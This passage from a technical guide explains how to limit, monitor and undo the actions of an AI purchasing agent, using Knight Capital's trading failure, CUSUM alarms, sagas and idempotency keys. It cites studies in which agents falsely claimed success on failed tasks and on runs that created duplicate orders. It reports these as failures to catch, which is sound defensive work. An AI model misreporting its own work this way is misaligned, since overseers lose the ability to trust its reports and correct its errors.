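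Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and $3.15 billion of unintended sales, and lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

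Knight had limits, but they couldn't stop the router. The account where the unexplained shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but no software connected that limit to the router. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in under a second. The main monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits, so staff had to memorize them. A check on prices didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened.

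### Limits that need no diagnosis

A limit can stop a program before anyone knows what is wrong, because it depends only on what the program does. If the shop pays $5 a unit, a normal order costs $1,000, and the owner might set these limits:

| Limit | Setting | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on order size | 200 per order | A typing error that turns 200 into 2,000 | 200 cases, because the number is still 200 |
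| Cap on daily spending | $1,200 | 200 cases, which cost $12,000 | A needless $1,000 order every day |
| Rate limit | One order in seven days | Repeat orders from a count that keeps crossing 97 | A single order that is too large |
| Circuit breaker | Halt if purchases exceed sales by 400 units over 30 days | Surplus that builds up slowly | Orders that are too small |
| Stop switch | The owner blocks the agent's supplier login | Any further orders | Anything the owner doesn't notice |

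Each limit catches failures that the others miss, but none of them helps when the agent buys too little. The limits belong in the harness, at the last point before an order is sent. Knight had checks in the systems that fed its router but too few on the orders the router sent out. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, which would have exposed the fault whatever its cause. The shop's circuit breaker similarly compares purchases with sales. The harness must also check and record each order in a single operation, as with a commit guard, or two runs that start together could both pass the rate limit.

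When Long and colleagues gave each agent in the beer game a fixed budget, costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen, they report a fall of 3% in one experiment and 22% in another. The second experiment limited spending to twice total customer demand, and the cost of the worst game fell by 45%.

A loose cap still allows large swings. Amar's game limited each order to 60 units, when customers bought about 12 per period. The cap blocked very few of the agents' orders, and the bullwhip effect developed almost entirely within it.

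Stopping the shop's agent also stops its orders. At a count of 97, the shop has just under five days of stock, so somebody has to place the next order by hand. The supplier's software may register the pause as falling demand and reduce the supplier's stock just before the shop places a large order, so the harness should notify the supplier that ordering has paused. The stop switch also has to work independently of the agent, because AWS's engineers found that many of their repair tools relied on the program that had failed.

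### What a cap costs the shop

Suppose the rate limit allows one order of 200 units in any seven days. The shop normally orders every ten days, so the limit rarely blocks an order. If a fault makes the agent order every hour, the shop receives 200 units in a week instead of thousands.

In a heatwave, customers want 40 units a day, or 280 a week. The agent correctly tries to order every five days, but the limit still allows only 200 units a week. Once the shelf is empty, the shop misses 80 sales a week for as long as the heatwave lasts. At 30 units a day, the demand after the competitor closed, it misses 10 sales a week.

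Allowing two orders a week would cover sales of up to 57 a day, but it would also let through a duplicate order, which leaves the shop with 400 units, or 20 days of normal sales. A second order on Wednesday would be identical whether it was a duplicate or the right response to the heatwave. Long and colleagues also warn that a tight limit can prevent an agent from responding to a real shock.

The owner can lose fewer sales by having the harness hold a blocked order and request a decision. During the heatwave, the owner could still lose 40 sales for each day without an answer. For an expected surge, such as Christmas, the owner can avoid the delay by setting a higher limit with an end date.

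### When limits are compulsory

American stockbrokers don't have a free choice about such limits. Under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to do the following:

- Block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit.
- Block orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, individually or over a short period.
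- Block orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The broker chooses suitable figures itself, so it still has to balance stopping errors against blocking good orders.

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when the router failed. In its 2011 review, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk accidentally used data from a disaster drill to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, didn't broadly consider whether it could block faulty orders from its other systems.

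Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule, according to the agency's announcement (2013). That was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost on the faulty orders.

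## Detecting errors that raise no alarm

The shop also needs ways to find errors that stay within every limit, such as buying too little or buying an ordinary amount for the wrong reason.

The agent's log is a poor place to look for these errors because it records whether each step ran, not whether it was right. In typical cases from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), a database query runs without an error but groups the figures by the wrong column, or an agent writes that it left out trial accounts when its query included them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 logged runs of seven agent frameworks. Those runs were security-related coding tasks, so the one-in-six share doesn't carry over to purchasing.

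Missing actions are even harder to find in a log, because a search can't match text that isn't there. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system in which language models read large numbers of agent logs. The model predicts the entry that a correct run would have left, searches for it, and then compares the runs that have it with the runs that don't.

The shop therefore has to compare the log with something outside it. Four kinds of check do this.

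| Check | What it catches | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | A trigger that has stopped | Hours | A run that takes place but does the wrong thing |
| Reconciliation | Orders that never reached the supplier, phantom stock | A day for orders, up to months for stock | Errors that both records share |
| Input monitor | A new pack size, an ignored filter | No delay, since it runs before the action | Wrong values that look plausible |
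| Outcome monitor | A lasting change in demand or delivery times | Days to weeks | Changes too small to stand out from chance |

### Heartbeats for runs that never happen

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it is working. Suppose the shop's trigger checks the stock every hour and saves the time after each check. A second program, on another machine, reads that time every hour and alerts the owner if it is more than two hours old. The owner then learns that the trigger has stopped within about three hours, instead of discovering it from an empty shelf up to two weeks later.

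A trigger that waits for events needs a different signal, because ten days without an event is normal. The stock system can send a test event for an imaginary product every morning, and the harness can confirm that it arrived. This also tests the subscription that carries the real events.

A heartbeat covers only the jobs that someone has listed. In the system Wu studied, a new daily job passed its tests and went live but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule. Three small bugs hid the omission, one of them in a tool that reported success after the scheduler had rejected its change. Wu then built a program that compares the jobs that should exist with those on the schedule. At first the program also corrected the schedule during its checks, but a bug made it create duplicate entries three times, so Wu made the checks read-only.

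Monitors can fail too. One of Wu's watchdog programs crashed on malformed text and stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it. During a nine-hour outage of the messaging gateway, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed one, another logged a warning without alerting anybody, and a restart script reported success without checking. Since then, Wu's rule has been that an alarm must not depend on the system whose failure it reports. If the shop's alerts go out through the agent's own email account, an expired password can stop both the orders and the alert that they have stopped.

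A regular heartbeat shows only that the trigger is running. With phantom stock, which is in the records but not on the shelf, the trigger reads 110 units every hour and places no order, while the heartbeat stays regular.

### Comparing two records

Reconciliation means comparing two records that different people or systems keep. Every evening, the harness can fetch the supplier's list of orders and compare it with the shop's ledger. If an order is in the ledger but not on the supplier's list, the supplier never received it, even if the agent reported placing it. An order that is only on the supplier's list may be a duplicate, or the owner may have placed it by phone. The owner finds out about either mismatch within a day, often before the goods have left the warehouse.

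The comparison can catch only errors that change the fields it includes. If the agent orders 200 cases instead of 200 single items, the error shows up in the total price, which is $12,000 instead of $1,000. If the confirmation repeats only the number 200, the two records match and the cases are delivered with the error undetected.

Agents may also make fewer false claims when someone else can check them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also examined agents in simulated customer service. They falsely reported success in nearly half of the airline and retail tasks they failed, but in 3% of the failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Telecom was the only group of tasks with such a check, and it differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

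The supplier's list can't reveal phantom stock, so somebody has to count the shelf. If the shop loses one unit a week, a count every three months keeps the error to about 13 units, which is less than the safety stock of 17. A sudden error is worse, because if a delivery arrives 50 units short and nobody notices, the record can stay wrong for three months, with an empty shelf in every order cycle. Counting deliveries on arrival would prevent this. Another good time to count is when the trigger fires, because few units are left to count and the agent is about to act on the recorded number. But the trigger won't fire if phantom stock keeps the record above 97.

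A mismatch between two records doesn't show which one is wrong. The person counting may have missed a box in the storeroom, so a large correction deserves a second count.

A failed comparison can also look like a perfect match. The longest failure in Wu's study was a backup that didn't work for 60 days. The tools for diagnosing it lacked permission to inspect the disk and returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. If the shop's program can't log in to the supplier's site, it must report that it couldn't compare the records, not that it found no differences.

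### Checking data before the agent uses it

An input monitor tests data before the agent acts on it. For the shop, it might check that the stock count isn't negative, the catalogue page is less than a day old, and the pack size is the same as in the last order. It should also reject error messages that end up in the data. In Wu's system, a bug saved error messages from failed requests as news for a language model to analyze. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user.

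Some wrong data looks correct on its own. As described earlier, many public interfaces ignore a filter with a slightly wrong name and return everything. Dip and colleagues catch this by sending extra queries whose answers must add up:

matching records + non-matching records = all records

Suppose the shop has placed 36 orders with its supplier, and one is still open. If the filter works, a query for open orders returns 1 and a query for all other orders returns 35, for a total of 36. If the supplier's server ignores the filter, both queries return all 36 orders, and the total is 72.

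Dip and colleagues tested what should happen after a check fails. Seven open-weight models had to count the catalogue records that matched certain conditions, but the catalogue's server misapplied the conditions and reported success.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The harness warns the model | 70.1% |
| The harness warns the model, which may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
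| The harness withholds the number | 1.7% |

The models often noticed the warning but gave the number anyway, and 40% of the wrong answers after a warning mentioned it. Explicitly allowing the models to give no number helped, but error rates still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Three newer models from the GPT-5.6 family gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs without a check, and in at most 1.4% when the harness withheld the number. Detecting an error should therefore change what the harness allows, in addition to warning the model.

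The seven models almost always answered that they couldn't determine the count, which avoids a wrong number but doesn't supply the right one. If the shop's agent can't establish how many orders are open, the harness must not treat the answer as zero, because that could cause a duplicate purchase. It can instead get the count from the ledger or ask the owner.

The check also misses errors when a faulty answer still adds up. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised later, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. A version that tried to repair the numbers automatically produced 49 wrong ones in 216 tasks and marked them as verified.

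Many tools allow no exact test of this kind. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) instead derive rules from earlier runs. These rules can catch errors such as a negative price or an old error page. When a result breaks a rule, their software warns the agent and lists other tools that might provide the data. On tasks with deliberate faults, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain came from the list of alternative tools, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the list. Detection fell to 46% for faults outside the patterns the rules covered.

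No input rule of this sort would notice that the competitor has closed. Daily sales of 30 are a perfectly valid number.

### Detecting a change in demand with CUSUM

An outcome monitor compares actual results with the results expected under the operating assumptions. The shop can track daily sales, delivery times and the stock left when a delivery arrives. It can detect a change sooner in figures that it gets more often. The shop learns its sales every day but gets a delivery only every ten days, so it may take several weeks to tell a lasting delay from one late truck.

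For daily sales, a standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up small excesses that would mean little on any one day:

C = max(0, previous C + today's sales − 20 − 2.5)

The expected value is 20, and 2.5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. If the sum C falls below zero, it resets to zero, so a quiet month can't offset a later rise. The alarm goes off when C exceeds 25.

The allowance determines which changes the method detects best. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), it works best at half the size of the shift to be detected, so an allowance of 2.5 suits a rise of 5 units, from 20 to 25 units a day. The limit of 25 is five standard deviations of daily sales.

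Suppose the competitor closes on Wednesday night.

| Day | Sales | Sales minus 22.5 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 18 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wednesday | 21 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Thursday | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Friday | 33 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Saturday | 29 | 6.5 | 21.5 |
| Sunday | 34 | 11.5 | 33 (alarm) |

The sum also gives an estimate of the new demand. It has been above zero for four days, so average sales since the change are about 22.5 + 33/4, or 30.75 a day. With that figure, the reorder formula gives 140, close to the correct 137 for a demand of 30.

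A second sum is used to detect a fall in sales. It adds 17.5 minus each day's sales, resets at zero in the same way and has the same limit.

### How long detection takes

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average waiting times for this design, with both sums running. It compares them with those of a simpler rule, which checks each day separately and raises an alarm when sales are more than three standard deviations from the mean. For the shop, that means sales above 35 or below 5. The last column adds the shop's 4-day lead time to the CUSUM's delay.

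| Average daily sales | Days to alarm, CUSUM | Days to alarm, single-day rule | Days until extra stock can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (false alarms) | 465 | 370 | – |
| 22.5 | 38 | 155 | 42 |
| 25 | 10.4 | 43.9 | 14 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8 |
| 35 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 7 |

The CUSUM detects moderate changes much faster than the single-day rule, which is slightly faster for very large ones. According to the chapter, many users run both.

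The last column shows why even a good alarm can't prevent every shortage. In the eight days before extra stock can arrive, sales of 30 a day would require 80 units more than planned, and the safety stock is 17. The shop doesn't lose all 80 sales, because the agent keeps ordering under the old rule during that time. Still, the alarm mainly protects later order cycles. If the supplier also slows to 7 days, the extra stock takes three more days to arrive.

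These are averages, and they depend on the shop knowing its normal sales. According to the documentation for SigmaXL, a statistics program, the standard figures assume that the mean and standard deviation are known and that the change begins when monitoring does. If the true standard deviation of the shop's sales is 6 instead of 5, false alarms come about every 115 days instead of every 465.

### Choosing between delay and false alarms

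A lower limit gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. With a limit of 20 instead of 25, the shop would detect a rise to 25 a day in about 8 days instead of 10, but it would get a false alarm about every 168 days. One small shop could easily handle that. A retailer with 500 similar products would get about three false alarms a day, and more than one a day even with a limit of 25.

False alarms cost more than the time spent reading them if the agent recalculates the reorder point after each one. The textbook chapter warns that such needless adjustments, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming called "tampering", increase variation. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry into the cause before anyone changes the rule. (Who should receive it is a matter for a later section.)

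After the owner corrects the reorder point, both sums can restart at 12.5, halfway to the limit, to give a faster warning if the correction was wrong. This cuts the average time to detect a rise of 5 units from 10.4 days to 6.35, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

### Weekends, slow growth and empty shelves

The calculation uses the same expected value for every day. Suppose the shop sells 16 units on an average weekday and 30 on each day of the weekend. The overall average is still 20, but an ordinary weekend lifts the sum to 15. If chance adds another 10 sales, the alarm goes off, which would happen on about one weekend in 13. Giving each day its own expected value fixes this, with 16 for a Tuesday, 30 for a Saturday and a separate figure for Christmas.

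The expected value should be the same 20 that went into the reorder formula, since the alarm is meant to reveal when that 20 is out of date. Updating the expected value from recent sales can hide slow growth. If daily demand grows by one unit a month, it is never far above last month's average, so the sum stays low. After a year, customers want 32 units a day, and the reorder point is still 97.

The standard figures also assume that each day's sales are independent, which isn't true during a heatwave. The ISO standard *Control charts* treats such dependence as a special case. It also has separate methods for counts of events, which suit a product that sells only a few units a month.

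Empty shelves can also delay the alarm, because the shop records what it sold rather than what customers wanted. Suppose demand jumps to a steady 30 units a day just after the agent has placed an order with 97 units in stock. The shop sells 30 units on each of the first three days, and the sum reaches 22.5. On the fourth day it has only 7 units left to sell, so the sum drops to 7 and the alarm comes on day seven instead of day four. By then the stock is down to 110 units, and even an immediate order arrives too late to prevent a second shortage, of about 10 units.

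If the program skips days when the record shows an empty shelf, the sum stays at 22.5 and the alarm comes on day five, early enough to prevent the second shortage. If it counts those days, two days without a sale push the lower sum to 35, which looks like a collapse in demand and could lead the agent to order less for an empty shelf.

With phantom stock, the record still shows 110 units, so the program doesn't skip those days and the lower sum triggers the alarm. The first response to an alarm about falling sales should therefore be to check the shelf.

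### Monitoring the agent's own steps

The checks described so far apply to any program that places orders, with or without a language model. A monitor can also follow the agent's steps during a run. Partnership on AI recommends monitoring before an action, during it and across the whole series of steps, because no single check catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures.

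The necessary records may not exist either. A later report from Partnership on AI, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that current agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, add that storing every step is expensive. They suggest monitoring high-risk agents most closely and using resource-intensive checks only where a lighter one has found something suspicious. Anthropic used this approach for filters that detect policy violations in its models' output, and cut the extra computation they required from 23% to about 1%.

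A monitor also needs the right measure of time. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) tested a monitor whose score rose when a coding agent ran into trouble and then faded with a half-life of 150 seconds. Modgil replayed the same actions from 20 logged runs at different speeds. With a second or less between actions, the score had no time to fade, and once the alarm went off it stayed on. With a minute between actions, the score crossed the alarm limit in only one run, and with longer gaps it never did.

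A CUSUM that counted errors per action gave identical alarms at every speed, but it wasn't selective, sounding 26 times in a typical run. An alarm that sounded only when the fading score first crossed its limit went off at most three times per run. Only one run had human judgements of when to intervene, and on that run Modgil found that such alarms didn't reliably match the judgements.

The shop's agent places an order every ten days. If the monitor's error score halved every day, it would shrink to about a thousandth of its value between orders, so a mistake on one order would barely count by the next. The score should decay with each order instead of each day. A heartbeat still has to use the clock, because a run that never happens produces nothing to count.

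### Letting software or a second model judge the run

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, trained conventional classifiers to recognise faulty runs from features such as the number of steps and tools. On a stock-market assistant, the best classifier was right about 98% of the time. However, 62% of the runs were faulty, far more than a working business should see, and the definition of a fault included openly reported errors and any repeated use of a tool. The classifiers mainly missed short runs that took a wrong path but whose measured features looked normal. An agent that fails to check for open orders and buys 200 units would leave a similarly short, normal-looking log.

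A second language model can read the log and judge whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on the customer-service tasks. None exceeded an AUC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where guessing gives 0.5. They tended to rate a run as successful when the agent's closing message was confident, and giving them the full task specification didn't help.

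A simple classifier based on word frequencies found 72% of the false successes when it could flag 10% of runs for human review. The best judge found 13% under the same limit. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Newer judges might narrow the gap.

Giving a judge better evidence may help more than improving the judge. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, a judge with the power to block results left 70.8% of answers wrong when it had only the ordinary results, but 6.1% when it also had extra queries whose results had to add up. For the shop, the equivalent evidence is the supplier's order list.

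### Testing the alarms

If a monitor never raises an alert, the system may be healthy or the monitor may be broken. Wu deliberately introduced a fault that a new check should have caught, and discovered that 67 automated checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The shop's owner can test the monitors in the same way by pausing the trigger for an afternoon, deleting an order from a copy of the ledger and feeding the CUSUM a week of invented sales at 35 a day. Each test should produce an alert on the owner's phone.

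Even working checks mostly catch faults that someone has already thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards would stop 13 from recurring. Wu therefore spends half an hour a week reading the system's output as an ordinary user would, which still finds more faults than the automated checks. Similarly, a shop owner can look at the shelf in person.

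## Undoing actions already taken

Finding an error is useful only if someone can still do something about it. The shop's agent can undo some actions completely and offset others at a cost, but it can't reverse or offset the rest. It may also be unable to determine whether an action took place.

### Exact reversal, compensation and neither

| Action | Can the agent undo it? | What remains afterwards |
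|---|---|---|
| Set aside $1,000 of the month's budget | Yes, by releasing the money | Nothing |
| Order 200 units | Only by cancelling or returning them | Fees, and the supplier's wasted work |
| Book a carrier | Only by cancelling | Perhaps a fee |
| Email the staff | No, though it can send a correction | People have read the first email |

Cancelling or returning the order is a compensation, a new action that offsets one that can't be erased. The supplier still received the order, and its software may already have reacted to it.

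*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns these classes into a score to decide what an agent may do. Before each action that changes something, the software looks for a series of steps that would reverse it. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a compensation scores lower depending on what it loses, and an irreversible action scores 0. A series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks anything below 0.80.

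In tests with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, this approach raised task scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest scored lower. In retail, five of the six did worse. Blocking actions can prevent mistakes, but also useful work. For example, if cancelling an order costs a fee, a strict threshold could stop the shop from ordering at all. The classes are more useful for deciding how to carry out an action than whether to allow it.

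### One purchase as a saga

A saga is a series of steps that take effect one at a time, each with a compensation, an action meant to undo it if a later step fails. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. Databases usually make a group of changes all at once or not at all, but this works badly when the changes take hours and other users need the same records.

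Suppose the supplier's van has broken down, so the shop has to arrange its own transport. On Tuesday the agent plans four steps:

1. Reserve $1,000 in the budget.
2. Order 200 units from the supplier.
3. Book a carrier for Saturday.
4. Ask the staff to clear the storeroom by Saturday.

The carrier has no van free, so step 3 fails and the agent never sends the email. It then cancels the order and releases the $1,000. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the general rule in terms of steps T and compensations C. If step j fails, the full sequence is

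T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent released the $1,000 first and the supplier then refused to cancel, the money might already have been spent on another purchase.

A completed saga leaves no half-finished order, but the shop still has 97 units on the shelf and none on the way. Once the harness records the cancellation, the trigger can fire again. Unless the harness also gives the agent the reason the last attempt failed, the agent may place the same order, ask the same carrier and cancel again.

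### When the compensation doesn't work

The carrier might instead accept the booking on Tuesday afternoon and withdraw at 17:20. The supplier packs orders at 17:00, so the agent can no longer cancel for free and can undo the purchase only by returning the goods. If a second carrier charges $60 more than the first, hiring it is probably cheaper than a return. An agent should therefore compare the cost of undoing the earlier steps with the cost of finishing the purchase another way.

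By 17:20 the staff have also received the email. One of them has agreed to come in early on Saturday and turned down other plans. After a correction, this person knows the delivery is off but has still lost those plans.

The cancellation can also fail. If the supplier's website stops responding while the agent is cancelling, the agent doesn't know whether the order still stands. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a compensation, such as this cancellation, as an ordinary action that can be late, fail or have an unknown result. The paper's software doesn't undo a step while anything that depends on it exists or could still take effect. In the shop, the $1,000 would stay reserved until the supplier confirmed the cancellation.

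### Working out what to undo

Programmers of an ordinary booking system know the steps in advance and can write a compensating action for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the software has to work out the compensating actions at run time.

SagaLLM, by the same two researchers as ALAS, has language models plan the whole task first, including a compensation for every step. It records each step's inputs, results and reasons, along with a graph of which steps depend on which. Separate agents check the work. When a step fails, the software follows the graph to find which steps to undo.

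RAC, built by Perera and colleagues, needs no plan. It logs every tool call the agent makes. After an error, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then uses a language model to find another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes back through the log and undoes everything. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise, a language model infers the pairing.

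Perera and colleagues added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. Each system attempted each task three times using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down briefly | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

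The flight task is closest to the shop's purchase. When the researchers repeated it with GPT-5.4, none of the four systems succeeded, so a log and a rollback program don't guarantee a clean result. Three attempts are also too few to rank the systems. The original SagaLLM code didn't run properly, and Perera and colleagues repaired it, so the comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM. Still, the comparison shows a risk of planning everything in advance. In an extra run on the permanent breakdown, without the usual limits, SagaLLM made ten new plans and used 5 million tokens before it stopped without completing the task.

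A test can also count giving up as success. In simulated telecom support, an agent could pass by handing the customer to a person, as long as it left no unfinished changes behind. SagaLLM passed 100% of the tasks but completed only 2%, while RAC passed 99% and completed 99%.

If RAC can't find a tool that reverses an action, it treats the action as having nothing to undo, which is dangerous for a shop. With a supplier that has no online cancellation, it would release the budget while 200 units were still on their way. The harness should list such an order as "not undone". RAC also undoes everything or nothing, so if the staff email failed and retries didn't help, it could cancel a good order.

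STRATUS undoes repairs when a severity score shows that things have got worse. According to Kang and colleagues, it divides repairs into short transactions and saves the state before each one, and an undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken so that it can reverse them. This method depends on harm showing up quickly. An order for 200 cases instead of 200 units, for example, would look harmless until the delivery arrived.

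### An order that may or may not exist

Suppose the agent sends an order to a supplier and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, the supplier may have accepted it but the reply was lost, or the request may be waiting in a queue and about to take effect. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

The agent could send the order again, or check the supplier's list of orders first. If the supplier supports it, the agent could also use an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the supplier recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The table shows the number of units the shop ends up buying.

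| What happened to the first request | Send again | Check the list, then send if it's missing | Send again with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Accepted, but the reply got lost | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Still in a queue | 400 | 400 | 200 |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested these choices in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, such as billing, email and support tickets. The six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always checked before retrying. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models.

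Checking the list of orders often failed to prevent duplicates when the first request had not yet taken effect. With a 90-second delay, the leading models found no order on the list and sent another, creating a duplicate in 56% of runs. The rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

A better model can't fully solve this by checking more carefully. Li proves this by comparing a case in which the first request is lost with one in which it arrives very late. The agent sees exactly the same things in both cases until the late request arrives. An agent that always completes the purchase when the request is lost must at some point send the order again. It will therefore also resend the order when the request is only late, and the purchase will be made twice.

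An agent can avoid the problem by waiting if it knows the longest time a request can take. In the next table, success means the required action happened exactly once.

| Method | Success when the request takes 90 seconds | Success when it takes 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per task with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
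| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available everywhere, and the harness attaches them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

A shop can wait more easily than a payment page can, because an hour's delay reduces the shop's stock cover by about two units, while a customer at a checkout would have left by then. But few services state how long a request can take, and without that figure the agent can't know when it is safe to stop waiting.

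### Making the key work

When every simulated service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry. The harness should therefore create the key before the first request and attach it to every retry.

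What the key identifies also matters. If the shop's harness builds it from the triggering event's number, two runs started by the same resent event share a key, and the supplier accepts only one order, which prevents the 400-unit purchase described earlier. If the harness builds the key from "200 units of this product", the supplier may mistake the next order, ten days later, for a repeat and ignore it.

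Some services delete keys after a time, so a retry after a long weekend may count as a new order. Li's simulated billing service, modeled on the payment company Stripe, returns an error if a key is repeated with different details, for example if the agent changes 200 units to 204 on its second attempt. Before Li changed the simulated services, only 2 of the 11 actions that needed a key accepted one.

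Software underneath the agent can cause duplicates that are not visible to the model, because many programming libraries automatically repeat failed requests. When Li turned on automatic retries, the share of runs with exactly one action fell from 72% to 50%. The shop should turn them off for any order without a key.

A safety layer can also make a model less careful. One of Li's tools checked the service before any retry and told the model it had done so. With late requests, GPT-6 Sol then went from asking a person for help in 12% of runs to 3%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The tool couldn't see queued requests either. When a service offered no way to check, the leading models asked for help in 87% of runs with a fault and caused fewer duplicates than when they could check.

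The agents' own reports rarely revealed the mistake. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task. An unjustified retry may cause no duplicate only because the first request happened to fail, so *RetryBench* (2026) marks it as an error either way.

### Why the shop's log can't settle the question

After the timeout, the shop's log contains the entry "order sent at 14:00, no reply", whether or not the supplier accepted the order. A more detailed log wouldn't help, because the information about whether the order was accepted is in the supplier's system.

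The log is still useful if the harness records the order and its key before sending anything. If the computer crashes in between, the log will show after a restart that an order may have gone out. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) marks such an action "unknown". After restarting, the software may request a receipt if the supplier offers one, but it doesn't treat the order as failed or resend it blindly.

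The shop then has to decide how to count the 200 uncertain units. If it treats them as on order and they don't exist, it may notice only on Saturday, with 17 units left. A replacement order would take four more days to arrive, so the shop would miss about 63 sales. If it treats the units as missing and orders again without a key, it may end up with 400. The uncertain order should therefore block a second purchase for a few hours while the harness checks whether the first went through, but the block should not last until Saturday.

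Zhu and colleagues built software that keeps a list of everything that could have happened, given the replies so far. It allows an action only if that action would be safe in every case on the list. A planner then chooses whether to check, wait, retry, undo a step, continue with unrelated work or hand over to a person.

The planner safely finished 28 of 37 simulated cases. Two sets of fixed rules and a simpler planner that looked one step ahead also finished 28, using the same safety check. The full planner used 9.5 seconds of computing in total, compared with 0.14 for one of the rule sets, and saved very little in fees. A shop could reasonably start with rules such as "retry with the same key, otherwise check, then wait, then ask".

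Planning advice helped two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. They safely finished 30 of 58 cases with the planner's suggestions and 9 of 58 with the evidence alone. They proposed 123 unsafe actions with the suggestions and 317 without them, and the safety check blocked them all. Nobody tested whether suggestions from the simple rules would have worked as well. The software knew every way each service could behave, including possible delays, and a shop rarely knows that about its supplier.

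### Holding back what can't be undone

The agent can't unsend an email, but it can wait to send it until everything else has succeeded. In the purchase above, the staff email already comes last. An agent that chooses its own steps may send it first, so the harness has to enforce the order.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built software, described in *Atomix*, that lets actions take effect immediately if the agent can reverse or compensate for them. When the agent tries to send an email, the software stores it and tells the agent that the email is queued. It sends the email only after the whole group of actions is complete and earlier work on the same orders or records has finished. If the group fails, the software deletes the email and compensates for the actions that have already taken effect.

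The test used 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because a step had failed or the agent had read outdated information.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Act first, compensate later (saga) | 400 |
| Restart from a saved state | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
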